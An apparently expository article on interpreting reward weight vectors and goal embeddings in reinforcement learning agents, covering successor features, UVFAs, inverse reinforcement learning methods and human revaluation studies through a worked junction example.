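In the junction example, the tasks "reach the apple" and "reach the thorn" have the reward weights (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which share no nonzero entries. Their goal embeddings, (1, 0) and (0.9, 0), point in the same direction because the agent reaches both by going Left. Moving the thorn to the right-hand path, one step beyond the turn like the water, leaves its reward weights unchanged but changes its embedding to (0, 0.9), the same as the water's. The embedding therefore depends on the layout of the environment as well as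 on the goal.

The weight vector w cannot itself serve as the embedding, however u(s) is chosen, because optimal value is not linear in w. At the junction, the weights (1, 0, 0) give an optimal value of 1, since the agent goes Left for the apple, and the weights (0, 1, 0) give 0.9, since it goes Right for the water. If optimal value were an inner product of w with a fixed vector, the sum of these weights, (1, 1, 0), would give 1.9. But the agent can't take both paths, so the best it can get is 1. Any embedding that turns optimal value into an inner product must therefore be a non-linear function of w.

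In general, the optimal value is the highest of many inner products, one for each policy:

V*(s, w) = max over π of ψ^π(s) · w

where ψ^π(s) holds the successor features of following π from s. Each inner product is linear in w, but the maximum is not. Barreto and colleagues point out that their own agent, which takes the maximum over its stored policies, can be seen as a UVFA with w as the goal. So w can be the input to a UVFA, even though it can't be the embedding.

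A goal embedding can lose some of the information in w. Suppose the junction has the side door again, so the agent can take the apple and leave before the thorn. The best policy avoids the thorn whether its weight is −0.5 or −5, so every state has the same optimal value in both tasks. The two tasks have identical columns in a table of state values, and factorising the table gives them the same embedding. An observer could tell from the weights, but not from the embedding, that the thorn penalty is ten times as large in one task.

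The individual numbers in v(g) also have no fixed meaning. For any invertible matrix A, replacing v(g) with Av(g) and u(s) with A⁻ᵀu(s) leaves every value unchanged. Reward weights can be transformed in the same way if the features are mixed to match, but the features can be tied to events such as picking up an apple, which fixes what each weight refers to. A UVFA has no such features, so two agents trained on the same goals can have identical values but different embeddings, and even the angle between two goals can differ. The factors in the four-room maze were readable partly because of the axes that the factorisation produced. Transforming the embeddings does preserve proportions, so v(thorn) is 0.9 times v(apple) for any A, as long as the vectors u(s) span the whole space.

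Instead of interpreting the numbers, an observer can compute u(s) · v(g) for states they recognise. If the goal is a single state, the values rise towards it, so they show where it is. To recover rewards, the observer has to work backwards through the Bellman equation. When each action has one certain outcome, the reward is

r(s, a) = Q(s, a, g) − γ · (highest Q in the next state)

with the last term set to 0 if the task ends there. For the thorn goal at the original junction, Left has a value of 0.9 and the best value in the next state is 1, so the first step has a reward of 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. This is correct, since the reward comes with the thorn itself. But the calculation needs accurate values. An error of 0.1 in each of the two values can shift the result by 0.19, and values can be inaccurate at ranks that are high enough for good behaviour.

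### What the embedding adds to the goal itself

When someone gives an agent a goal, an observer can usually inspect it directly. In Ms. Pac-Man, the goal network's input was the pellet's position on the screen, given as two numbers. The network computes the embedding v(g) from this input, so v(g) can't contain any information about the goal that the input lacks. Likewise, the w in the robot-arm experiment contained only the information the researchers had put there.

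The embedding can still show how the agent treats a goal. If two goals have the same v(g), the agent assigns the same values to both and behaves the same way. This matters most when the goal is hard to interpret, as with an image or a sentence. Suppose a household robot receives a photograph of a table with a cup on it. The goal could be to go to the table, fetch the cup or reproduce the lighting. An observer could compute embeddings for goals that are easy to describe and check which ones give values similar to the photograph's across many states. Comparing values is safer than comparing distances between embeddings, because the distances depend on the choice of A.

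An observer learns more from reading w if the agent computes it from its observations before receiving any reward, as Barreto and colleagues suggest it could. At the junction, a sign might show the current price of water, and a network might turn an image of the sign into weights. The observer could then read w to see how the agent had interpreted the sign. If the sign showed 0.5 and the water weight were 0.7, the observer could tell, before the agent moved, that it had misread the sign.

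Such weights are predictions, so the observer can test them by comparing φ · w with the rewards that follow. Their accuracy depends on what the network learned in training. If expensive water always came with a blue sign, the network may have learned to respond to the sign's colour instead of the price.

### Do agents use the structure of a goal embedding?

The loop in the Lava World embeddings suggests that the agent relies on it to find its way. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea in simulated mazes. The agents learned from fixed sets of recorded behaviour and received each goal as a code, such as a list of its distances from up to 256 landmarks. The researchers compared codes that a network had learned against exact distances calculated from the map. They also tried exact distances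 with added noise, and a code of random numbers that identified the goal's location but contained no distances.

In a large maze for a four-legged robot, one type of agent succeeded in 32.2% of attempts with the learned code, 30.0% with exact distances and 31.9% with random numbers. These differences are well within the noise. The strongest distortion kept nearby goals in almost perfect order but tended to rank distant ones in reverse. It lowered success by only about 5 to 6 percentage points, which could also be chance. Sakib and colleagues conclude that these agents take from the goal "little more than its identity".

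Of nine comparisons between exact and learned codes, six showed no clear difference, two favoured the exact code and one favoured the learned code. The largest gap was 19.5 points in favour of exact distances, for an agent with a contrastive critic in a simpler maze. In the large maze, a better description of the agent's own position helped far more. Attaching the random code to the position instead of the goal raised success by almost 40 points. The study covers only navigation from position and joint readings, and the benefit of better position codes didn't extend to manipulation tasks.

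The agent performs as well with the random code, whose numbers have no meaningful structure, as with a map of distances. An observer therefore can't take a meaningful pattern in a goal code as evidence that the agent uses the pattern. This result doesn't fully apply to v(g) in a two-stream UVFA. Sakib and colleagues varied the code that enters the agent's networks, and those networks can build their own embedding from any code that distinguishes the goals. In a two-stream UVFA, v(g) enters the inner product directly, so its structure affects every value.

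### Contrastive critics: when the embedding does act as weights

Many recent agents learn goal values with a critic, a network that scores actions. They train it by comparing states that followed an action with states that didn't, using neither a table nor the Bellman equation. Such a critic learns about the value of an action, which *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (2026) defines as the probability that the agent is at the goal after a random delay, where each delay is γ times as likely as the delay one step shorter.

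Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, studied an agent of this kind that always pursues one goal and never receives a reward. Its critic is again an inner product, u(s, a) · v(g). Training raises the product for an action and a state that followed it, and lowers it for unrelated states. With ideal training, the result is

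u(s, a) · v(g) = log p(g | s, a) − log p(g)

where p(g | s, a) is the probability of being at g after the random delay and p(g) is the average of this probability over the agent's experience. If an action doubles the usual chance of reaching the goal, the product is log 2, or about 0.69. For a single goal, log p(g) is the same for every action, so the ranking of actions is correct. Comparisons between goals are less safe, because a rare goal can have a high product even when the agent is unlikely to reach it.

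The study connects this critic to successor features. In it, the network v embeds ordinary states as well as the goal. Bastankhah and colleagues assume that, after training, u(s, a) equals the average embedding of the states that follow the action. The product then becomes

u(s, a) · v(g) = (1 − γ) · E[ v(s₀) · v(g) + γ v(s₁) · v(g) + γ² v(s₂) · v(g) + … ]

where s₀ is the current state, s₁ the next one, and so on. This has the form of Q = ψ · w. The state embeddings serve as features, u(s, a) as successor features apart from the constant 1 − γ, and v(g) as reward weights. The agent behaves as if each state gave a reward equal to its similarity to the goal, v(s) · v(g).

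This doesn't contradict the calculation at the junction. A contrastive critic estimates where the agent's current policy leads, and a fixed policy's value is linear in the weights. Schaul and colleagues' UVFA estimates optimal values, which are not linear in the weights. The assumption is only approximate in general. The method scales all embeddings to length 1, but the average of different vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1. The equation can then hold at best up to a factor, which may differ between actions.

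Bastankhah and colleagues tested the interpretation by changing embeddings and observing the agent in a four-room maze. When they gave a patch of one room the same embedding as the goal, the agent visited that room much more often. It often detoured through the patch even on runs where it reached the real goal. When they gave all the states in a room the opposite of the goal's embedding, the agent avoided the room and found other ways to the goal. A label on a weight needs this kind of test, although the researchers changed v(s) and not v(g).

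The implied reward can change while the goal stays the same. At the start of training, all states look similar to the goal. As the agent explores without finding the goal, the states it visits become less similar to it, which drives the agent to places it hasn't tried. Once it finds the goal, similarity rises along the successful path. A high v(s) · v(g) early in training therefore means that the agent hasn't yet ruled out s, and only later that s lies on the way to the goal. When placed near the goal, the agent went to the closest region that resembled the goal, even if there was a shorter path to the real one.

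In another experiment, the agent received a random vector instead of a goal embedding, and the vector corresponded to no place in the maze. The agent explored room after room, and the embeddings of the visited states moved away from the vector until they were roughly at right angles to it. An observer who assumed that every goal embedding refers to some state would have looked for a destination that didn't exist.

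### Weights over subgoals that change along the way

Goal-conditioned values can also be combined with explicit weights. *VaDar* does this for long robot tasks such as loading a dishwasher, which a designer divides into ordered subgoals. The critic learns a separate value Q(s, a, g) for each subgoal, and training pushes the policy towards actions with a high weighted sum:

Q_agg(s, a) = Σ w[g] · Q(s, a, g)

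The sum runs over the subgoals. The paper defines four rules for changing the weights as the agent completes subgoals. For a task with three subgoals, they give the following:

| Subgoals completed | Current only | Current and later | Next only | Next and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |
| First | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
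| First and second | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

The default, "next and later", gives the first subgoal a weight of 0 at the start of the task, although the agent has to complete that subgoal before any other. The first subgoal still matters, but the value of the second already includes the work on it, because the agent can't reach the second without completing the first. Likewise, a goal embedding isn't a set of reward weights, because a value for a goal covers everything on the way to it.

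The weights are better read as a training rule, since the weighted sum is also not the expected return for one fixed reward. Q = ψ · w requires weights that stay constant over the future. The rule makes a difference on the hardest tasks. In the dishwasher task, the two versions that included later subgoals learned to succeed reliably, while "current only" and the agents that received the current subgoal as an input did not. But quite different weights can lead to similar performance. A version that trained the critic on every subgoal and the policy only on the last one, with weights of (0, 0, 1) throughout, came close to the default on several tasks.

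After training, the policy acts on the state alone, without the subgoals or the weights, so the robot doesn't have to check subgoals while it works. In one experiment, however, the researchers kept the critic and used it to choose among four actions proposed by a fixed policy. This raised the success rate on a tool-hanging task from 32% to 77%, and an observer could have read the weights at every choice. In normal use, the robot runs without the critic, so an observer can infer what it is pursuing only from its behaviour.

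## Recovering weights from behaviour

An observer can often see what an agent does but not the rewards it receives. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain the agent's behaviour. With successor features, this means finding weights w that give the chosen actions the highest ψ · w. Unlike reward regression, which fits an observed reward on every transition, this method uses only the agent's choices, and many different weights can produce the same choice.

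### What one choice of Left reveals

Suppose an observer knows the layout of the original junction, without the side door, and sees the agent go Left. If the agent always takes the better action, its weights must satisfy

w_apple + 0.9 · w_thorn ≥ 0.9 · w_water

The choice shows only that the agent's weights satisfy the inequality. The true weights, (1, 0.5, −0.5), satisfy it with 0.55 against 0.45, but so do (0, 0, 1), which reward only thorns, and (0, −1, 0), which only penalise water.

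Further choices narrow the possibilities. Suppose the observer also sees the agent at the side door, and then at a place where it can either drink now or wait for an apple:

| Observed choice | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Goes Left at the original junction | w_apple + 0.9 · w_thorn ≥ 0.9 · w_water |
| Leaves by the side door instead of walking into the thorn | w_thorn ≤ 0 |
| Waits six steps for an apple instead of drinking now | w_water ≤ 0.53 · w_apple |
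| Drinks now instead of waiting seven steps for an apple | w_water ≥ 0.48 · w_apple |

If the apple weight is 1, the water weight must now be between 0.48 and 0.53. The thorn weight could still be anything from −0.63 to 0. The water weight is known much more precisely because the observer varied the delay until the agent switched its choice, and nobody has done the same for thorns.

The weights (2, 1, −1) also pass all four tests, and so does the zero vector, which makes every action equally good. More choices of this kind can't rule out either vector, because each choice only implies that (ψ(chosen) − ψ(rejected)) · w is at least 0, which remains true when w is doubled or set to zero.

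Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this set for rewards that depend only on the current state. Such a reward is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it cancels when actions are compared. The policy is then optimal exactly when, in every state, its action leads to next states with at least as high an average value as any other action would. Values are linear in the rewards, so each comparison is a linear inequality, like the one at the junction. A reward of zero everywhere is always a solution, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes.

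Ng and Russell therefore added a rule for choosing one solution. It favours rewards under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin, within a limit on the size of the rewards. If the weights at the junction must lie between −1 and 1, the widest margin for Left comes from (1, −1, 1), which would mean that the agent likes thorns and dislikes water. The rule can also penalise large rewards. With a penalty of 0.95 per unit of weight, the answer becomes (1, 0, 0), because only the apple adds more to the margin than the penalty subtracts. The agent made the same choice in both cases, so the two answers differ only because of the penalty.

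The observer also has to know how the agent plans. In the earlier side-door example, the agent went Right at a water weight of 0.7 only because it had no stored policy that used the door. An observer who assumed perfect planning would reason that Left was worth at least one apple, so 0.9 · w_water must be at least w_apple and the water weight at least 1.11. They would mistake the effect of the agent's limited set of policies for a strong preference for water.

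### Noisy choices and relative strength

Real agents don't always take the better action, and their inconsistency is informative. A common model makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(Q/ν), where the temperature ν sets how noisy the choices are. At the original junction, Left leads by 0.10. With a temperature of 0.1, the agent goes Left about 73% of the time, and an observer who sees this frequency can work out that

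(w_apple + 0.9 · w_thorn − 0.9 · w_water) / ν = 1

This is an equation instead of an inequality, so it gives the strength of the agent's preference for Left. It also excludes the zero vector, which would predict an even split. With known features, the frequencies at three suitably different junctions determine all three weights, apart from the common factor 1/ν. An agent with weights ten times as large and a temperature of 1 would make the same choices with the same frequencies.

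The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the observer models the noise. The agent in the four rooms moves at random on 15% of its steps, so it goes Left 92.5% of the time however small Left's lead is. An observer who assumed the exponential model with a temperature of 0.1 would infer a lead of 0.25, although the actual lead is 0.10.

### Matching features without recovering the weights

For some purposes the ambiguity doesn't matter. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wanted a learner that performs as well as an expert whose reward nobody has written down. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights w. A policy's feature expectations, μ(π), are the expected discounted sums of the features it collects, which are its successor features at the starting state. The policy's return is therefore w · μ(π).

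If the learner's feature expectations equal the expert's, both get the same return whatever the weights w are. If the match is only approximate, the returns differ by at most ε, provided that the absolute differences between the two vectors add up to at most ε and no weight is larger than 1 in absolute value (McGill University lecture slides, 2024).

The algorithm finds the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy on the learner's list by the largest margin. It then finds the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list, and repeats. It stops when no weights give the expert a clear advantage.

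At the junction, an expert that goes Left has the feature expectations (1, 0, 0.9). A learner that starts by going Right has (0, 0.9, 0). The weight vector of length 1 that best separates these two vectors points along their difference, (1, −0.9, 0.9), so the weights are about (0.62, −0.56, 0.56). The best policy for these weights is to go Left, so the learner matches the expert exactly and the algorithm stops. But if the expert's true weights are (1, 0.5, −0.5), the recovered weights have the wrong signs for both water and thorns.

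Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their method may never recover the expert's reward function. The post *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the fitted function as a classifier that distinguishes the expert's strategy from the learner's attempts. This seems the right way to read the weights in the example, because they pick out features on which the two policies differ. These include the thorn, which the expert may have put up with only to get the apple.

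*Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) illustrates the ambiguity with a grid of nine squares and two features. For each square, the combinations of discounted features that policies can achieve from there form a polygon. The polygon for the top-left square has five corners, each optimal for a different range of reward weights. The five corners divide the full circle of possible directions of w between them, so knowing exactly which corner an optimal agent reaches from that square still leaves a range of 72 degrees on average. Starting the agent from other squares can narrow this range.

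### Reward differences that behaviour can't reveal

More observations resolve some of these ambiguities, but others remain however long the observer watches. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues work out which changes to a reward function leave behaviour the same. If the agent follows the exponential model and the observer knows its temperature, there are still two kinds of change the observer can't detect.

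One is potential shaping. It assigns a number F(s) to every state and adds F(s) − γF(s′) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose F is 1 for the state just after the apple and 0 for all other states. The reward for the apple step falls by 0.9 to 0.1, and the reward for the thorn step rises by 1 to 0.5. Left is still worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The weights (0.1, 0.5, 0.5) therefore predict the same choices at the original junction, with the same frequencies, as (1, 0.5, −0.5), although the thorn now appears to be a reward.

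The side door can reveal the difference. Leaving through it involves no apple, water or thorn, so any weights on these features give it a reward of 0. Under the weights (0.1, 0.5, 0.5), the agent would therefore usually walk on into the thorn, and an observer who sees it leave can reject those weights. But a network that learns the features from behaviour can add one for the door, with a reward of 1. Shaping adds exactly this amount to the door step, so the altered reward again explains everything the agent does.

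The other hidden change moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average reward. At the unreliable stream, for example, an observer can't tell a reward of 0.5 per drink from one of 0.3 per visit until the stream's reliability changes.

An agent that always takes the best action reveals even less about its weights, because its choices show only which action is better, not by how much. Occasional mistakes therefore make the weights easier to recover, provided the observer has the right model of those mistakes.

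### ΨΦ-learning: one vector for each demonstrator

The methods of 2000 and 2004 rely on features that a designer supplies. *PsiPhi-Learning* (Filos, Lyle and colleagues, 2021) learns the features as well. Its agent, the ΨΦ-learner, works on its own task while it watches other agents pursue unknown goals in the same environment. It sees their states and actions but not their rewards. All agents share one set of features φ, and each demonstrator k has its own successor features ψᵏ and weights wᵏ, which Filos and colleagues call preferences.

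Two losses train these quantities. The imitation loss is the average of

−log [ exp(ψᵏ(s, a) · wᵏ) / Σ_b exp(ψᵏ(s, b) · wᵏ) ]

over the demonstrator's recorded actions a, where the sum runs over all available actions b. It is low when the exponential model gives the observed actions a high probability. This loss alone could explain a choice of Left by changing either the predictions or the weights, and it doesn't involve φ at all.

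The inverse temporal-difference loss connects the predictions to the features:

‖ ψᵏ(s, a) − φ(s, a) − γψᵏ(s′, a′) ‖

Ordinary training learns successor features that agree with known features, whereas here the features have to agree with the successor features. If ψ is (1, 0, 0.9) for Left and (0, 0, 1) for the next step, the features of the first step must be (1, 0, 0.9) − 0.9 × (0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0), which is one apple. Once both losses are low, φ · wᵏ estimates the demonstrator's reward.

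Filos and colleagues prove that perfect minimisation recovers each demonstrator's reward only up to a positive factor and potential shaping. They interpret the direction of wᵏ as the demonstrator's goal and its length as how greedily the demonstrator pursues it. Large rewards and a low temperature both make an agent more consistent, so the length can't distinguish between them. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights encourages vectors with few large entries, though it had little effect on performance.

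To test the inferred rewards, the researchers trained a new agent on them and measured its return under the true reward. A score of 1 equals the return of the same kind of agent trained on the true reward. The table gives averages over three runs for a driving task at a roundabout, a grid with coloured coins (CoinGrid) and a video game that the agent plays from pixels (FruitBot). ITD is the inverse temporal-difference method. Behaviour cloning and SQIL imitate actions without producing an explicit reward, and GAIL infers a reward by training a classifier.

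| Method | Roundabout | CoinGrid | FruitBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| SQIL | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| GAIL | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| ITD | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.35 |

ITD did best in two environments and about as well as the others in FruitBot, where every method fell far short of an agent with the true reward. These scores measure the behaviour an inferred reward produces. A correctly shaped reward has the same best policy as the true one, so a score of 0.92 doesn't show that the inferred weights were close to the true weights.

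Filos and colleagues drew the four learned features over the map of the coin grid and found that one responded most to red coins and one to green, while the other two both responded to yellow. An observer could therefore label the weights there, although the weight on yellow coins would be split between two entries. After the learner's task changed, it needed only one episode of reward regression to reach the maximum score on all four new combinations of coin rewards and penalties.

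The ΨΦ-learner also fits the shared features to its own rewards, which helped it model the other drivers. At the roundabout, ITD alone predicted their actions on held-out data with a little over 80% accuracy, about the same as behaviour cloning. Adding the learner's own experience of several tasks raised accuracy to about 95%, presumably because the features no longer had to be learned from choices alone.

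### BASIS: learning the features from rewards first

Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022), in *Basis for Intentions*, take this idea further and learn the features entirely from rewards before any demonstration. Their method, BASIS, first practises several tasks with known rewards. It learns one set of features and one set of successor features for all the tasks, and a separate weight vector for each. When it observes an expert with a new goal, it starts from the average of the practice vectors and adjusts the weights and successor features with the same two losses as the ΨΦ-learner, while keeping the features fixed. Letting the features change too made little difference in the one environment where the researchers tried it.

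Fixing the features removes much of the ambiguity that reward shaping creates, because the reward can then change only within the features' span. But the practice tasks have to resemble the expert's goal, which Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge is the method's main limitation. With few demonstrations, the estimate also stays close to the average of the practice tasks' weight vectors, so an observer could mistake that average for the expert's goal.

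The tests covered three environments. In a grid with red, orange and green fruit, the agent practised picking one colour at a time. The expert then showed an 80% preference for red and a 20% preference for orange. On a simulated highway, the expert kept a distance of 10 from the car in front and a speed of 28 metres per second. The roundabout test also used a new combination of speed and distance.

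Abdulhai and colleagues claim that BASIS recovers the reward up to 10 times more accurately than methods trained on inverse problems, and earns up to 15 times more true reward than leading imitation methods. They present these results as curves, without a table, and don't link either multiple to a particular experiment. The few numbers in the text are more modest. In the fruit grid, BASIS was still 15 below the expert's return of 40 after 10,000 demonstrations. Its return of 25 would be 15 times an imitation method's only if that method earned less than 2. On the highway, BASIS kept to the expert's preferred lane 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the imitation method IQ-Learn.

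The claims about efficiency have better support. On average over ten seeds, BASIS surpassed the final performance of every other method in all three environments with less than a third of the demonstrations. In the fruit grid, it predicted the expert's reward better after 100 demonstrations than the other methods did after 1,000.

Accurate reward predictions didn't guarantee good behaviour. In the fruit grid, the prediction error was lowest after 100 demonstrations, but the return was still well short of the expert's after 10,000. This may be partly because most steps in such a grid have no fruit, so a vector that predicts almost no reward everywhere can have a small average error. On the highway, BASIS predicted the reward better than competing methods after a single demonstration, perhaps partly because its starting vector already reflected ten practice tasks.

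Practice accounted for only part of the improvement. A version without practice that kept the successor features and the imitation loss matched or beat all three comparison methods in the fruit grid and on the highway. It did poorly at the roundabout, where a version with practice but no successor features beat two of the three comparison methods.

### Weight vectors for individual people

The same model applies when the choices come from people. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) use it to personalise the reward models that train language models. A reward model usually gives an answer the same score for everyone. Theirs learns shared features φ from many people's comparisons of answers and gives each person h a separate weight vector w_h. Person h's scores for answers A and B differ by w_h · (φ(A) − φ(B)), and the larger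 this difference is, the more likely h is to prefer A.

For a new person, the system keeps the features and fits only the short vector, so a few comparisons can be enough. In experiments with language models, the method clearly beat a shared reward model when the training data contained a lot of disagreement, and otherwise did about as well as the alternatives.

A comparison of two answers involves no sequence of actions, so the observer doesn't have to model how the person plans. But the observer can learn only from differences between answers to the same prompt. If someone likes polite answers and both candidates are equally polite, the observer learns nothing from the choice about the weight on politeness. The features are also learned, so it is no easier to say what each number in w_h stands for than in other learned designs.

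Psychologists have studied the reverse problem, giving people explicit weights and observing how they use them. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning in Humans*, Tomov, Schulz and Gershman (2021) had participants make two choices in a row to reach places with different amounts of several resources. The value of each resource changed from task to task, so participants faced a new w in a familiar environment. The researchers compared the participants' choices with the predictions of successor features and generalized policy improvement, a UVFA, and ordinary planning and value learning.

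The study consisted of three exploratory experiments and a large preregistered one. Participants who learned the task behaved as if they were applying old policies to the new weights, as a successor-feature agent does. *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, a later brain-imaging study with 38 participants, also found that people reused their best solutions from training when these were rewarding in the new task.

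These results support successor features as a model of how people choose once they know the weights, but they don't show that an observer could recover the weights from the choices. If anything, they suggest that recovery is harder, because an observer who assumes full planning would misread people who reuse old policies, as with the agent in the side-door example. The experimenters know which weights they gave each participant, so such data would be well suited to measuring the size of these errors.

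### Fitting both vectors to the same agent

An observer who has both an agent's rewards and its choices could fit a weight vector to each and compare them. Agreement would show that the agent acts as though it were maximising its observed rewards, at least in the situations the data cover. It would be weak evidence if the coin always lay at the exit, because neither fit could separate the coin's weight from the exit's.

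Comparing the vectors entry by entry could mislead. The agent's choices don't determine the scale of the weights, so the observer has to ignore the vectors' length, and shaping can change their direction too. The weights (1, 0.5, −0.5) and (0.1, 0.5, 0.5) are about 83 degrees apart but predict identical behaviour at the original junction. A better test is whether the reward-fitted vector predicts the agent's choices in new places as well as the choice-fitted one does.

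How informative the result is depends on the agent. A successor-feature agent computes its choices from w, so a sound method should recover w from those choices, up to the usual ambiguities. A mismatch would point to inaccurate predictions, missing policies or a wrong model of the noise. An ordinary deep network has no such vector, so agreement there would be more informative. In the CoinRun experiments, an observer who separated the coin from the end of the level could expect a mismatch. Weights inferred from the rewards would favour the coin, while weights inferred from many agents' choices would favour the end of the level.

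It isn't clear that anyone has fitted one vector to an agent's rewards and another to the same agent's choices. The ΨΦ-learner comes close, fitting its own vector to rewards and the demonstrators' vectors to choices, all over the same features. Treating the learner's own recorded actions as another set of demonstrations would supply the missing vector. BASIS also comes close. Abdulhai and colleagues measured how far the choice-fitted φ · w was from the expert's true reward, but they didn't fit a second vector to that reward, which would have shown how much of the error came from the features and how much from relying on choices.

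## Does the vector state what the agent values?

Suppose an observer has overcome these difficulties and knows that an agent's weights for apple, water and thorn are exactly (1, 0.5, −0.5). It is tempting to conclude that the agent values apples most, cares half as much about water and dislikes thorns. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The vector causes the agent's choices.
2. Its entries have a fixed meaning.
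3. Nothing else in the agent carries preferences.
4. The vector is the agent's own standard, and not just a record of the reward signal.
5. Steering choices in this way is enough for valuing.

### Setting the weights by hand

If an agent always takes the action with the highest ψ · w, its weights cause its choices by construction. But many agents use ψ · w only to train a separate policy network, which chooses the actions. The policy in *VaDar*, for instance, acts on the state alone after training, so editing the weights then would not change its actions.

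We can test this by changing only w and observing the agent's choice. A good test uses a prediction that could easily fail. For example, at the original junction, the agent should still go Left with a water weight of 0.60 but go Right with 0.62. If it switches between those two values, it is very probably computing ψ · w. Doubling all three weights is a useful control because it should have no effect. A large random change is less informative because a network may behave oddly on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

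The observer also has to stop the agent from updating its weights. Suppose someone raises the water weight to 0.7 while the reward for a drink is still 0.5, and the agent keeps updating its weights with a learning rate of 0.1. The agent goes Right at first, but after six drinks the weight has fallen to 0.606 and the agent goes Left again. Anyone who checked only at the end would think the weights had no influence.

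If one vector both selects the policy and scores the actions, the observer should change the two copies separately. An agent that responds only to changes in the policy-selecting copy is using the vector as a code for a policy. Passing the test shows only that the vector affects behaviour, because a vector tuned for performance would also pass, even if it described the reward badly.

### Revaluation tests

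Researchers can't set a person's weights by hand, so psychologists change the rewards and see how quickly behaviour follows. In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017), Momennejad, Russek and colleagues had 58 people learn sequences of three images that led to different rewards. The participants then saw only the later part of each sequence, after the researchers had swapped either the rewards at the ends (reward revaluation) or which final image followed which middle one (transition revaluation). Finally, the researchers asked the participants which starting image they now preferred.

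Either change should reverse the preference, but nobody had seen the starting images since the change. To get the answer right, participants had to combine what they had just learned with what they already knew. Whether they could do this depends on what they had stored:

| What the learner stores | Changed rewards | Changed transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Action values | No adjustment | No adjustment |
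| A successor representation and separate rewards | Immediate adjustment | No adjustment until it experiences the whole path again |
| A step-by-step model for planning | Immediate adjustment | Immediate adjustment |

The junction shows why. With a water weight of 0.7, the agent goes Right because it values Right at 0.63 and Left at 0.55. Suppose someone swaps the water and the thorn, then shows the agent the far end of each path but not the way there from the junction. Left is now worth 1.63 and Right −0.45. But the agent's stored predictions for the junction haven't changed, so it still goes Right and treads on the thorn.

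Momennejad and colleagues' participants adjusted more to changed rewards than to changed transitions, which neither stored action values nor pure planning would predict. But they did adjust to changed transitions to some extent, and took longer to answer in that condition, so Momennejad and colleagues explained the results with a mixture of a successor representation and planning. In a second experiment, participants chose their way through the rooms of a castle. In one condition, new rewards changed which second choice was best, but the stored predictions for the first choice were still based on the old second choice. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* reports that people had difficulty in this condition too.

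For the first premise, an immediate response to new rewards is good evidence that an agent stores what things are worth separately from where its actions lead. It doesn't show that the agent uses successor features, because a planner responds immediately too. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) notes that researchers have traditionally taken adaptation to changed rewards and to changed transitions as signs of planning. A successor representation differs from a planner in that it responds slowly to changed transitions. This makes w harder to interpret, because an agent with up-to-date weights can still act out of habit.

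### Whether the entries keep their meaning

Rescaling or mixing the features changes the individual weights without changing any behaviour, so an observer can't interpret a weight without knowing its feature. The agent also needs ψ and w to use the same features. Suppose an update switches the reward regression to measuring apples in grams, but the stored predictions are still in whole apples. The apple weight falls to 0.01 per gram and the weights still fit the rewards perfectly, but Left now scores 0.01 − 0.45 = −0.44, so the agent goes Right as if apples were worthless.

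Even when a feature is well labelled, its weight may not show what the agent values. If the apple feature responds to anything red and round, a weight of 1 could mean that the agent values apples or that it values red, round things. An observer could test this by putting a red ball on the path, but an agent that goes to the ball may have mistaken it for an apple.

The philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of agency suggests that the meaning of a weight depends on the agent's history, which the vector doesn't contain. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates the theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system has a state that occurs when red pellets are in view, and because eating them is rewarding, learning connects this state to pecking. On Dretske's account, the state represents red pellets because its correlation with them helps to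 explain why the connection formed. By the same reasoning, a learned feature would stand for apples if its correlation with apples explained why training gave it a high weight. But if a coin always lies at the exit, even the history doesn't determine whether a feature stands for coins or exits.

### Preferences outside the vector

The third premise fails most easily. An agent with the weights (1, 1, −0.5), which give water the same value as an apple, should go Right, because Right is worth 0.9 and the alternative 0.55. But its successor features may not yet account for the thorn. The table compares such an agent with an informed one and with one that doesn't mind thorns.

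| Agent | Weights | Expected after Left | Value of Left | Value of Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | (1, 1, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0.9) | 0.55 | 0.9 | Right |
| Ignorant of the thorn | (1, 1, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.9 | Left |
| Indifferent to thorns | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0.9) | 1 | 0.9 | Left |

An observer who sees only the choice of Left can't tell whether the agent is ignorant or indifferent, which is another problem with fitting weights to choices. Knowing w would settle the question, but w alone would lead the observer to wrongly expect the ignorant agent to go Right. Explaining what the agent does requires both ψ and w.

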